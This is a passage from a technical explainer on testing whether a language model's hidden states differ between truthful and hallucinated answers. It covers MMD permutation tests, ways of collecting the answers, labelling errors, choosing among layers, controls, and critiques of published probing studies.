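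Scaling each hidden state to length 1 discards its original length. This helps if length mostly reflects something irrelevant, but if hallucinated states differ from truthful ones only in length, the test can no longer detect any difference.

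## How do you test truthful against hallucinated generations?

A significant permutation test shows that two groups of hidden states differ, but the difference may come entirely from the answers' topic, length or wording rather than their truth. What a result shows about hallucination therefore depends mainly on how the researcher collects the answers.

### Three ways to collect the answers

Some datasets supply a true and a false answer to every question, and the researcher can run the model over both. Both groups then contain the same questions, so they can't differ in topic or difficulty, but they can differ in how the answers are worded. In an example from Duan and colleagues, the question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The correct answer is "Nothing happens", and the false one, "You grow watermelons in your stomach", is three times as long. The model wrote neither answer,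 so its hidden states may not resemble those it computes when it hallucinates. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) report that their probe's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 with supplied answers to 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

Alternatively, the researcher can have the model answer many different questions once each, then label the answers. The model generates every answer itself, but the hallucinated ones come disproportionately from hard or obscure questions. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (2024) found that a model's states carry information about the risk of hallucination before it starts to answer, and *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that such signals from the question often inflate reported performance. A two-sample test could likewise detect a difference in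 question difficulty rather than in truthfulness.

Repeated sampling avoids both problems. The researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and keeps the questions that receive both right and wrong answers. The hidden state at the end of the question is the same every time, so any difference between right and wrong answers must arise while the model writes them. Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, collected 150 answers to each of 200 questions from each of 10 models this way. The drawback is that the data exclude any misconception the model repeats every time.

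| Design | Same in both groups | May differ along with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied answers to the same question | Question, and all states before the answer | Wording, length, and how natural the text is to the model |
| The model's own answers to different questions | Author of the answers, sampling settings | Topic, difficulty, length |
| Repeated samples for the same question | Question, author, sampling settings | Wording, length |

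Repeatedly sampling answers to the same question best isolates the effect of a wrong answer. To study errors that the model makes consistently, a researcher has to compare answers to different questions and control for differences between the questions.

### A protocol

The following steps use repeated samples.

1. Choose several hundred questions with short answers that can be checked. Set some aside for trying out layers and kernels, and don't use these in the final test.
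2. Sample about 20 answers to each question, and save the text and the sampling settings. If the model is right 80% of the time, 20 samples will include a wrong answer with a probability of 99%. If it is right 95% of the time, the probability is 64%.
3. Label the answers by a written rule, and have people check a random subset. Leave out answers in which the model says it doesn't know, as Ricco and colleagues did.
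4. Draw one truthful and one hallucinated answer at random from each question that has both.
5. Record one vector per answer, at a layer and token position chosen in advance. The last token of the first sentence is a reasonable position.
6. Fix the kernel, for example a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is the median distance between the pooled states.
7. Compute the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD, leaving out the comparison between the two answers to the same question.
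8. For each question, swap the two labels with a probability of one half, and recompute the statistic. Do this 999 times and calculate the p-value as before.
9. Run the controls described below.
10. Report the p-value together with the number of questions, the layer, the token position, the kernel and bandwidth, the labelling rule and the agreement between labellers.

Step 7 uses the simpler unbiased estimate of Gretton and colleagues because it leaves out comparisons between two answers to the same question, which resemble each other more than answers to different questions do. With 300 pairs, if similarity is 0.9 for answers to the same question and 0.6 for answers to different questions, including the 300 same-question comparisons lowers the estimate by 0.002 on average. The estimate would then be negative on average when being truthful or hallucinated makes no difference to the hidden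 states.

The squared MMD alone is hard to interpret because its scale depends on the kernel, as *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out. The AUROC of the witness function on questions not used to estimate the function is a more useful measure of the size of the difference.

### Why the labels must stay within a question

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) states that the permutation test relies on exchangeability. Answers that share questions break this condition. Moving a label from an answer about Canberra to one about penicillin changes the mix of topics in each group, even if truth has no effect on the hidden states. Swapping the labels of two answers about Canberra leaves the mix unchanged.

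Shuffling the truthful and hallucinated labels across questions can produce a false positive. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is always 0 for question A and 10 for question B. The model answers each question 100 times and gets 90 right on A but only 10 on B, so the coordinate averages 1 in the truthful group and 9 in the hallucinated group. If the researcher shuffles all 200 labels together, the difference between the group averages has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the observed difference of 8 looks highly significant. If the researcher shuffles labels only within each question, every shuffle gives a difference of 8 and the p-value is 1. This is correct because, for any given question, the coordinate is the same whether the answer is truthful or hallucinated.

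When every question contributes one answer to each group, shuffling answers across questions hides real differences. Suppose 100 questions are spread along a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10. For each question, the hallucinated answer lies on average 1 unit above the truthful one, and each answer also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Both groups contain the same questions, so the spread between questions cancels out of the observed difference. It doesn't cancel after a shuffle across questions, so the shuffled differences have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the real difference of 1 looks like chance. Swapping answers only within each pair reduces the standard deviation to 0.17, which puts the same difference almost six standard deviations from zero.

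With one pair per question, there are $2^n$ ways to label $n$ pairs, but reversing every label leaves the MMD unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/2^{n-1}$. A p-value below 0.05 therefore requires at least six questions, for which the minimum is 0.031.

Keeping all the answers instead of one pair per question still gives a valid test, as long as the researcher shuffles labels only within each question. But in the example with questions A and B, the difference of 8 between questions would contribute to every statistic and could hide a small effect of truth. Taking equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each question removes that contribution.

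### More tokens are not more answers

Treating every token as a separate observation makes it easy to get a significant result. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) did this with token entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about its next token. They generated 500 answers for each of 80 combinations of model and dataset, pooled the tokens of the faithful and hallucinated answers separately, and compared the two pools with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test was significant in 72 of the 80 combinations, although the median gap between the two cumulative distributions was only 0.10.

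To check that the tokens were close to independent, Villani and colleagues measured the correlation between the entropies of neighbouring tokens. The median correlation was 0.061, which they calculated would reduce the effective sample size by only about 11%. However, this correlation describes how tokens vary around the average of their own answer, so it doesn't detect differences between the averages of different answers. Such differences arise if, for example, every token in an answer to an obscure question tends to have high entropy.

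Even a weak resemblance within answers matters. If any two tokens from the same answer have a correlation $\rho$, and each answer has $T$ tokens, then $N$ tokens carry about as much information about an average as

$$\frac{N}{1 + (T-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 500 answers of 50 tokens and a correlation of 0.1, the 25,000 tokens are worth about 4,200. A test of the means that treats them as independent at the 0.05 level would then give a false positive about 42% of the time.

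A researcher who wants to use every token can still do so, provided the labels move with whole answers. The similarity of two answers $A$ and $B$ is then the average similarity of their tokens,

$$K(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{s \in A}\sum_{t \in B} k(s,t),$$

where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of tokens. This is a valid kernel, because it is the inner product of the two answers' average feature vectors. The test uses $K$ in place of $k$, with one point per answer, and swaps labels within questions as before.

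### What labelling errors cost

The earlier calculation for mislabelled answers assumed errors in only one group, but a judge usually makes both kinds. Let $a$ be the fraction of the answers labelled truthful that are really hallucinated, and $b$ the fraction of the answers labelled hallucinated that are really truthful. If the errors are random, each labelled group is a mixture of the two real populations, with mean embeddings

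$$\tilde\mu_p = (1-a)\,\mu_p + a\,\mu_q, \qquad \tilde\mu_q = (1-b)\,\mu_q + b\,\mu_p.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\tilde\mu_p - \tilde\mu_q = (1-a-b)(\mu_p - \mu_q).$$

The errors therefore multiply the MMD by $1-a-b$ and the squared MMD by $(1-a-b)^2$. With 10% errors in both groups, the MMD is 80% of its true value and the squared MMD is 64%. Since the squared MMD has to exceed a threshold proportional to $1/m$, the researcher needs about $1/0.64 \approx 1.6$ times as many answers to make up for the errors. Random errors can't cause a false alarm, because mixing two identical distributions leaves them identical.

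The fractions $a$ and $b$ are not the judge's error rate, since they also depend on how common hallucinations are. In the 80 combinations studied by Villani and colleagues, the share of answers labelled as hallucinations ranged from 4% to 78%, with a median of 27%. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of true answers and 10% of false ones:

| Share of answers really hallucinated | $a$ | $b$ | Squared MMD that remains |
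|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 64% |
| 27% | 4% | 23% | 53% |
| 4% | 0.5% | 73% | 7% |

When only 4% of answers are hallucinated, most answers in the "hallucinated" group are true ones that the judge flagged by mistake. Having a person check the flagged answers would help more than collecting many more answers.

Ricco and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and compared its labels with those of people on 1,000 answers, finding that they agreed on 87.9%. If the other 12.1% were random errors by the judge and made up the same share of each group, the squared MMD would fall to about 57% of its true value.

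### Choosing among 32 layers

A researcher who tests all 32 layers of Llama-2 7B and reports the best has 32 chances of a false alarm. If the layers were independent and each test had a level of 0.05, the probability of at least one false alarm would be

$$1 - 0.95^{32} = 0.81.$$

Trying three token positions at every layer would raise it to more than 99%.

The correction described earlier for several bandwidths, called the Bonferroni correction, gives each of 32 layers a level of $0.05/32 = 0.0016$, and the test needs at least 639 shuffles to reach it. *The Geometry of Truth* (2025) applied this correction to a comparison of 235 factual and 265 hallucinated samples at 13 layers, and found a significant difference at every layer. The differences were very large, but the measures it compared include how well a sample aligns with an embedding of the ground truth, so the results don't show that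 the hidden states alone would separate the groups.

As with similar bandwidths, this correction is too strict when layers resemble each other, as neighbouring ones usually do. If the 32 layers behaved like eight groups of four identical layers, testing each layer at the 0.05 level would give a 34% chance of at least one false alarm, instead of 81%. Testing each layer at 0.0064 would reduce that chance to 5%.

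A permutation test on the maximum over layers adapts to this resemblance automatically. The researcher applies each shuffle to all 32 layers at once and computes $T_{b,\ell}$, the statistic for shuffle $b$ at layer $\ell$, with $b=0$ for the true labels. Layers with larger values would otherwise dominate the maximum, so each statistic is put on a common scale:

$$M_b = \max_{\ell}\, \frac{T_{b,\ell} - \bar{T}_\ell}{s_\ell},$$

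where $\bar{T}_\ell$ and $s_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation at layer $\ell$ over all $B+1$ labellings. The p-value is the share of the $B+1$ maxima that are at least as large as $M_0$. If two layers are nearly identical, they reach their highest values under the same shuffles, so the second adds little to the maximum. The result is a single test of whether the states differ at any layer, and 199 shuffles are enough to run it at the 0.05 level.

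The researcher can also choose a smaller set of layers to test in advance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu fixed four layers before seeing any results, at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth, and used these depths for all 12 models. They report an AUROC of 0.898 at 85% depth and 0.741 at 20%. With four layers, the Bonferroni level is 0.0125, which requires only 79 shuffles.

### Controls

Comparing truthful answers with other truthful answers shows how large a difference arises without any hallucination. A random split of these answers will give a significant result about 5% of the time whatever the data, because it repeats the shuffling that sets the threshold. The two groups should instead differ in the same ways as the groups in the real comparison, except in hallucination. If the truthful and hallucinated answers come from different questions, the researcher can compare truthful answers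 to questions the model usually gets right with truthful answers to questions it usually gets wrong. A significant difference would show that the questions alone can produce one.

Villani and colleagues also compared faithful tokens with other faithful tokens and found no significant difference. But if both samples were drawn at random from the same pool, each contains tokens from nearly every answer, so this control would pass even if tokens from the same answer were strongly dependent. Splitting the pool by answer, so that all of an answer's tokens fall in the same sample, would be a stricter check.

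To check the procedure, the researcher assigns labels at random within each question and repeats every later step, including the choice of layer and bandwidth. In 200 runs at the 0.05 level, about 10 should be significant. More than 16 would suggest that information about the labels has leaked into one of the choices. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained probes on shuffled labels for a similar reason. On TruthfulQA, their probe's AUROC averaged 0.502 with shuffled labels and 0.729 with the real ones.

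To check whether the test has merely detected longer answers, the researcher can pair each hallucinated answer with a truthful answer to the same question that has about the same number of tokens. In the data of Villani and colleagues, length alone had a median AUROC of 0.562 for detecting hallucinations, so its effect was usually small but not zero. If hallucination itself makes answers longer, matching will remove part of its real effect, so the result is worth reporting both with and without matching.

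When the truthful and hallucinated answers come from different questions, the researcher should also run the test on the hidden states at the end of the question. A significant difference there can't come from what the model wrote. Running the same test on a separate model's embeddings of the answers would show whether wording is enough to separate the groups.

### What researchers have measured so far

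No published study appears to report the MMD between labelled truthful and hallucinated hidden states with a p-value from a valid permutation test. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* and *MMD-Flagger* use the MMD to score individual answers.

The study by Ricco and colleagues comes closest in design. They asked models with up to 32 billion parameters about 100 recurring events, each in 2020 and in 2022. They turned each answer into 384 numbers with a separate sentence-embedding model, so they analysed the meaning of the text and not the hidden states of the model that wrote it. For each question, they computed the distances between all pairs of correct answers and between all pairs of hallucinated ones. They measured the difference between these two sets of distances using the earth mover's (Wasserstein) distance, and compared the result with those from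 100 shuffles of the labels within the question. For most questions, the observed value was well above the shuffled ones.

This statistic detects whether one group is more spread out than the other, but it misses a pure shift. If the hallucinated answers formed a cloud of the same shape as the truthful ones but in a different place, the distances within the two groups would be the same. The MMD could detect such a shift, and the researchers could have run the test on the same data if they had also saved the hidden states.

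Ricco and colleagues also compared the two sets of distances with a Wilcoxon test, which checks whether values in one sample tend to be larger than in the other. *Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses this test too, and reports p-values below 0.01 for distances between the embeddings of answers. The Wilcoxon test assumes that the values are independent, but these distances are not, because 100 answers produce 4,950 distances and each answer affects 99 of them. This makes the p-values too small, as they are when tokens count as separate samples. Shuffling the labels gives more reliable evidence than the Wilcoxon test.

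The detection method in *HALLUSHIFT* (Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues, 2025) also measures "distribution shifts" in hidden states, but between layers rather than between truthful and hallucinated answers. It takes a token's vectors at two layers, two steps apart, and turns each into positive numbers that sum to one. It then computes the Wasserstein distance between the converted vectors and the cosine similarity between the original ones. It does this for many pairs of layers, for the attention outputs as well as the hidden states, and averages over the tokens of the answer. A small neural network, trained on labelled answers, combines these averages with features of the token probabilities into a score between 0 and 1. The labels come from BLEURT, a learned measure of how similar an answer is to a reference.

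With Llama-2 7B, HalluShift had a higher AUROC than HaloScope on TruthfulQA (0.899 against 0.786) but a lower one on the reading-comprehension dataset TyDiQA (0.876 against 0.940). The Wasserstein features alone gave 0.815 on TruthfulQA, and adding the token probabilities raised it to 0.885, so a good part of the performance came from the model's output. Dasgupta and colleagues report no two-sample test or p-value. They show that a trained classifier can separate the labelled answers, but not which differences between the populations it relies on.

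Hussain and Kantarcioglu obtained AUROCs of only 0.31 to 0.52 for HalluShift on six datasets. However, they used only the cosine distance between two layers and left out the trained network, so this is weak evidence against the full method. *CrossHallu* (2026) examined similar features in six models, using English and Arabic questions. On the Arabic version of TruthfulQA, one token-probability feature separated hallucinated answers from the others much better in some models than in others.

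## Is the difference more than a shift of the mean?

If truthful and hallucinated hidden states differ only in their means, a linear kernel is enough, and a characteristic kernel such as the Gaussian will reveal no further difference. When a dataset supplies the answers, a shift of the mean accounts for most of what classifiers can use. But the experiment that seems to rule out any other difference could not have detected one. The shift was also useless when researchers tried it on answers that a model had written itself.

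### How far one direction goes

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, ran three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) over true and false text from TruthfulQA (4,135 examples), the dialogue part of HaluEval (20,000) and the dialogue dataset FaithDial (5,848). They trained classifiers on the last token's hidden state, using the layer that worked best for each combination of model and dataset.

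The mean shift $\delta$ is the average hallucinated state minus the average truthful one. The table gives AUROCs on held-out examples, averaged over the nine combinations.

| What the classifier used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along $\delta$ only | 0.834 |
| $\delta$ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| All directions, discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| All directions, logistic regression | 0.928 |
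| All directions, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| All directions except $\delta$ | 0.499 |

Position along $\delta$ is, up to sign, the witness function of the linear kernel, so the value of 0.834 measures how well that function separates individual answers. The two groups lie about 1.5 standard deviations apart along $\delta$, although this direction accounts for less than 3% of the total variance.

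Correlations between coordinates can produce a gap like the one between 0.834 and 0.952 even when only the means differ, so the gap alone does not show a difference beyond the mean. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and hallucination raises the first by 1 and leaves the second alone. Then $\delta = (1, 0)$, and the first coordinate alone gives an AUROC of 0.76. The second coordinate is uninformative by itself, but subtracting 0.9 times it from the first removes most of the noise in the first and raises the AUROC to 0.95.

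Linear discriminant analysis finds this combination by weighting the coordinates with $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the within-group covariance matrix. $\Sigma$ is hard to estimate with about 4,000 coordinates, so the shrinkage version pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix before inverting it. This version closes 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the gap reflects the difficulty of estimating the covariance. They do not determine whether the remaining 0.032 comes from differences in shape or from the way the penalty on large weights suppresses noise.

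Answer length is not the main explanation for the classifiers' results. Length alone gave AUROCs of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval and 0.511 on FaithDial, and removing the part of the signal that length could predict changed the results by at most 0.003. These checks do not rule out wording or style as the explanation.

An intervention experiment by Lee and colleagues is harder to interpret because it is unclear which sign of $\delta$ they used. They added multiples of $\delta$, scaled to length 1, to the hidden states at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B and measured the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Accuracy varied by 0.058 over the range of multiples, from below the accuracy with any of ten random control directions to above all of them. Accuracy with the controls averaged 0.331 and ranged from 0.321 to 0.342. They describe adding a positive multiple as moving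 away from hallucination, but by their own definition $\delta$ points towards the hallucinated average. Either the experiment used the opposite sign, or accuracy rose as the states moved towards the hallucinated ones. The result suggests that the direction affects the model's choices, but it covers only one model and one dataset.

### Why removing the shift had to give chance

The fall to 0.499 is the article's most striking result, and Lee and colleagues take it as confirmation that the mean shift is necessary for detection. For a linear classifier, however, this follows from algebra. Removing $\delta$ from a state $x$ gives

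$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^\top x}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\,\delta.$$

Applying this to the two group averages makes them equal, because their difference was $\delta$ itself and nothing of it remains.

Logistic regression chooses its weights $w$ to minimise an average loss. Let $\pi$ be the fraction of training examples that are hallucinated. When the weights are zero and the constant term has its best value, the slope of the loss is

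$$\nabla_w L = -\pi(1-\pi)\,(\mu_{\text{hal}} - \mu_{\text{true}}).$$

If truthful and hallucinated answers have the same average hidden state, the slope of the loss is zero at zero weights. Because the loss is convex, a point with zero slope is a minimum, so zero weights minimise it. A penalty on large weights is also smallest at zero. The classifier then gives every answer the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

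*LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for removing a concept from hidden states, proves in general that no linear classifier can improve on a constant under any convex loss if and only if the group averages are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of image embeddings, points out that a logistic probe fitted after such a removal has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the same data "by construction".

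Lee and colleagues estimated $\delta$ on the training examples only, which is good practice but does not avoid the problem. They trained the classifier on those same examples, so it had nothing to learn and gave held-out examples nearly constant scores too. The same argument applies to the AUROC of 0.503 that they also report after subtracting each group's own average.

Suppose a coordinate takes the values ±1 in truthful answers and ±3 in hallucinated ones, and averages zero in both groups. A fitted linear classifier then scores 0.5, even though the square of the coordinate separates the groups perfectly. The experiment would therefore give a result like 0.499 whether or not the hidden states contain a difference of this kind.

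Real embeddings can keep a lot of information about an attribute after the group averages have been made equal. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tried to remove attributes such as gender from text embeddings. In one comparison, a classifier predicted the attribute with 88.0% accuracy before LEACE equalised the averages and 84.5% afterwards. Whether the same is true of hallucination has to be tested separately.

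Lee and colleagues offer some direct evidence on spread. For TruthfulQA, they computed the variances along each group's 20 main directions, and the two lists had a correlation of 0.964 to 0.982, depending on the model. But correlation doesn't depend on overall scale, so it would be exactly 1 even if every variance were twice as large in the hallucinated group. The comparison also leaves out where the directions point, so two groups stretched along different axes could have identical lists.

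Some of the alternative methods tested do not measure spread, although they sound as if they do. One finds the 20 directions along which the two covariance matrices differ most, then runs logistic regression on each state's position along them. The regression is linear, so it can use only differences in the averages.

### Testing what remains

A Gaussian-kernel test on mean-centred states could show whether truthful and hallucinated states differ in more than their means. The researcher subtracts each group's average from the states in that group, then computes the squared MMD between the two centred groups. A significant value would show a difference in spread or shape. One version of Saillenfest and Lemberger's method also equalises the averages before using a Gaussian-kernel MMD, but it then searches for a projection that makes the MMD between the groups as small as possible.

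Centring each group with an average estimated from separate answers leaves a spurious shift between the groups. In the earlier example with 4,096 independent coordinates, averages estimated from 300 other answers per group leave a squared difference of about $4{,}096 \times 2/300 = 27$ between the centred groups. A test with 300 answers per group rejects half the time when the squared difference is only about 1, so it would almost always reject because of estimation error alone.

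The researcher should subtract each group's mean from the hidden states of its test answers, and repeat this after every shuffle of the labels. Without the repeat, the true groups would have exactly equal means but the shuffled groups would not. The p-value is approximate because each centred state depends slightly on the others in its group, so the states are not exactly exchangeable. Running the procedure on random halves of the truthful answers would show whether the test rejects about 5% of the time, as it should at the 5% level.

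In thousands of dimensions, a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth is close to linear, so the test detects little once centring has removed the difference in means. Reducing the states to a few dozen directions, chosen from unlabelled answers, makes the kernel more sensitive to spread but may discard the directions in which the spread differs. Song and Chen's statistic includes a component that detects whether one group is more tightly packed than the other. This component needs no centring, because moving a whole group doesn't change the similarities within it, but it would miss other differences in shape.

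Lee and colleagues ran one experiment that could have revealed a nonlinear difference. They trained a small neural network with 256 hidden units on the original states, with $\delta$ still in place. Its AUROC was within 0.002 of that of penalised logistic regression in all nine combinations, and both averaged 0.952. Because a network can learn to use spread, this is evidence that spread adds little to the classification of supplied answers.

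It is weaker evidence that the distributions have the same spread, because the linear classifier leaves little room for improvement. Suppose a measure of spread, independent of the linear score, had an AUROC of 0.60 by itself. If both scores are normal with equal variances in the two groups, adding this measure would raise the AUROC only from 0.952 to 0.954, which is within the variation that Lee and colleagues observed. Yet with 300 answers per group, the groups' means on that measure would differ by more than four standard errors. Training the same network after removing $\delta$ would be more informative, because any score reliably above 0.5 would then have to come from something other than the shift.

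### Does the direction stay the same?

The direction of the shift depends heavily on the dataset. Lee and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.12 between the mean shifts from different datasets, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in about 4,000 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of 0.013, so the shifts are more aligned than chance, but only weakly. The probes for Mistral-7B averaged 0.931 within a dataset but only 0.703 when moved to another, even after adapting to 500 labelled examples from the new dataset.

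Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA into two halves with different categories of question, and the cosine between the halves' directions was 0.85, so sampling noise doesn't explain the low cosines between datasets. They argue that different datasets contain different types of hallucination, each with its own direction, and that quirks of the datasets matter less. But the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and the habits of the people who wrote the false answers. A direction that reflected those habits would also be similar in both halves and differ between datasets, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

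The most serious limit is that the mean shift found in supplied answers may not carry over to answers the model writes itself. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues used the mean shift from supplied TruthfulQA answers to score 817 of the model's own answers, 447 factual and 370 hallucinated. The AUROC was 0.477, which is indistinguishable from 0.5 because chance alone moves an AUROC by about 0.02 with groups of this size. The cosine between the shift in supplied answers and the shift in generated ones was −0.095.

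Generated answers may have a different mean shift, which a linear-kernel test on those answers could detect. But the evidence for a simple shift, including the neural network's failure to improve on a linear classifier, comes from text that the models read but did not generate. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to that setting. They also cite a 2025 study by Liang and Wang in which small neural networks beat linear probes at detecting hallucinated tokens in free-form answers.

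### Other evidence for and against a single direction

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, reached a similar conclusion with 11 models of 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They kept all the answers to a question in the same fold, so no classifier was tested on a question it had trained on. On TruthfulQA, the difference between the group averages alone gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.91. They then reduced the states to between two and eight directions and classified each answer by which group's average was nearer. This rule, nearest neighbours, a kernel classifier and a method that models covariance all came within 0.02 of a trained linear probe.

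These comparisons are useful evidence because they include methods that can use differences in spread. However, Cho and colleagues chose the directions by partial least squares, which looks for directions that vary with the label. As Lee and colleagues note, with two groups the leading direction is the mean shift by construction. Reducing the states this way could discard a difference in spread before the classifiers were applied. Cho and colleagues also used supplied answers. Their probes transferred poorly when trained on one dataset, with AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several datasets raised these to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

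An estimate of the average shift can be useful even with few labels. For GPT-2, Cho and colleagues reached 90% of the full-data AUROC with 25 labelled examples. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* also takes its correctness direction from the difference in averages over 50 labelled examples, but that direction separated answers on ARC-Challenge much less well.

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Single Direction of Truth* that a direction in the hidden states carries over between datasets. They gave a source text and a possible continuation to an "observer", a model that need not have written either. A linear probe then predicted from the observer's hidden state at the final full stop whether the source supported the continuation. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated texts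 that the probe flags. F1 was 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news summaries, and 0.75 on stories whose last sentence contradicted an earlier one. A probe trained on one news dataset lost little accuracy on the other.

Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B while it summarised news changed how often it hallucinated. At the strongest positive setting, 86% of summaries contained a hallucination. At the strongest negative setting, 35% did, but 84% were repetitive. When O'Neill and colleagues ran a probe over a million passages of unrelated text, the lowest-scoring ones were also consistently repetitive. The direction may therefore partly measure whether a text repeats what came before, and supported summaries do this more than invented ones.

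O'Neill and colleagues say that their probe results don't establish that the direction is unique. A linear probe always reduces a state to its position along one direction, so a high score shows only that one direction is enough for that dataset. Language models wrote the false continuations on request, so these may share patterns that ordinary hallucinations lack. The two datasets the probe transferred between so well were both made this way.

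*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained nonlinear probes, either small neural networks or small transformers, on models' own answers. Probes trained on one of four question-answering datasets and tested on another mostly reached AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.93, far better than the transfer that Lee and colleagues or Cho and colleagues found. This suggests that generated answers to factual questions share a signal across datasets. But probes that used only the question, before the model answered, reached 0.72 to 0.88 in most cases, so much of the shared signal may be the difficulty of the question. The success of a nonlinear probe also does not show that the signal is nonlinear.

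There is also some evidence that spread matters, although it concerns the tokens within one text. *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista et al., 2026) stacks the hidden states of a text's tokens into a matrix and counts the directions whose strength (singular value) is within a fixed factor of the strongest. It classifies a text as hallucinated when the count is high, and reports better detection than competing methods on two datasets and three models. The paper attributes the higher count to false claims activating traces of the conflicting facts, which spread the states over more directions.

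A test that keeps only the last token can't detect a difference in how an answer's tokens are spread, whatever its kernel. Averaging the tokens and applying a linear kernel would also fail, because averaging removes the spread. The earlier kernel $K(A,B)$, which averages the similarity over all pairs of tokens from two answers, could detect the difference if that similarity is Gaussian. The researcher would need to match the answers by length, since the tokens of a longer answer can spread over more directions.

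### A test or a trained probe?

A trained probe can itself serve as a two-sample test. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The researcher takes equal numbers of truthful and hallucinated states, splits them at random into a training set and a test set, and trains a classifier on the training set. If the two distributions are the same, each guess on the test set has a 50% chance of being right. The number of correct guesses out of $n$ then follows a binomial distribution, which gives the significance threshold without any shuffling. With 300 test answers in total, an accuracy above about 54.7% is significant at the 0.05 level.

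If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \epsilon$, the test at level 0.05 has

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - 0.822}{\sqrt{1/4 - \epsilon^2}}\right).$$

If the classifier's accuracy is 55%, the test has a power of 54% with 300 test answers and 94% with 1,000. If the accuracy is 60%, the power is 97% with 300 test answers. The researcher has to divide the answers between training, which raises $\epsilon$, and testing, which raises $n$.

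The binomial threshold assumes independent answers. If the data contain one truthful and one hallucinated answer to each question, the two should go either both in the training set or both in the test set. The researcher can count the test questions for which the hallucinated answer gets the higher score. If truth makes no difference to the hidden states, this happens half the time, so the count follows a binomial distribution.

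*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) gives a theoretical reason to use the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of its accuracy. The odds that a state is hallucinated, multiplied by a known constant, equal the ratio of the hallucinated density to the truthful density at that state. A test built on estimated probabilities therefore approximates the likelihood ratio test, which is the most powerful test when both distributions are known.

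Which method has more power depends on how the groups differ and how many labeled answers there are. The table compares the linear-kernel MMD with a classifier on the example with 4,096 independent coordinates, where hallucination shifts one coordinate by one standard deviation, using 300 answers per group. The classifier estimates the mean shift from half the answers and scores the rest by their position along that direction.

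| Test | Answers per group used for testing | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-kernel MMD | 300 | 50% |
| Mean-shift classifier, difference in average score | 150 | 31% |
| Mean-shift classifier, accuracy | 150 | 24% |

The classifier does worse because 150 answers per group are too few to estimate one direction well in a space with thousands of dimensions. The MMD test avoids estimating a direction and uses all the answers to decide whether there is a shift.

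A probe does better than the kernel test when there are enough labels to learn how the coordinates vary together. In the example with two correlated coordinates, the linear kernel measures only the distance between the averages, while a probe learns to subtract the shared noise, which more than doubles the separation. Lee and colleagues' penalised classifier had an average AUROC of 0.952, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 88% if its scores are normal with equal variances. At that accuracy, a test on 20 held-out answers would be significant about 97% of the time, but training the classifier took thousands of labelled examples.

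In experiments by Lopez-Paz and Oquab, a small neural network detected the difference between categories of research papers every time in five comparisons, while the full MMD test had a power of 0.876 to 1. On photographs of facial expressions, the two had almost equal power, at 0.997 for the network and 1 for the MMD test.

If only the spread differs, linear probes and linear kernels both fail, so the researcher needs a nonlinear classifier or kernel. For a few hundred of a model's own answers, when the kind of difference to expect is still unknown, the Gaussian-kernel test is the safer starting point because it needs no training set and, at the median bandwidth, loses little or no power against a shift of the mean.

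## Does a hallucinated answer lie further from its prompt?

With one vector per answer, a two-sample test can compare groups of answers but can't score a single answer. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG*, by Oblovatny and colleagues, scores individual responses by keeping a vector for every token. The prompt's tokens form one sample, the response's tokens form the other, and the MMD between them gives the response a score.

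The score has opposite meanings in the paper's two versions. In the June 2025 version, hallucinated answers lie closer to their prompts than grounded ones. In the journal version, catalogued in Russian as *Распознавание галлюцинаций в больших языковых моделях с RAG на основе вероятностных расстояний* (2026), they lie further away. Both versions beat chance on the same question-answering data, so neither direction is likely to hold throughout a model. The direction probably depends on which attention heads the researchers select.

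### From one exchange to a score

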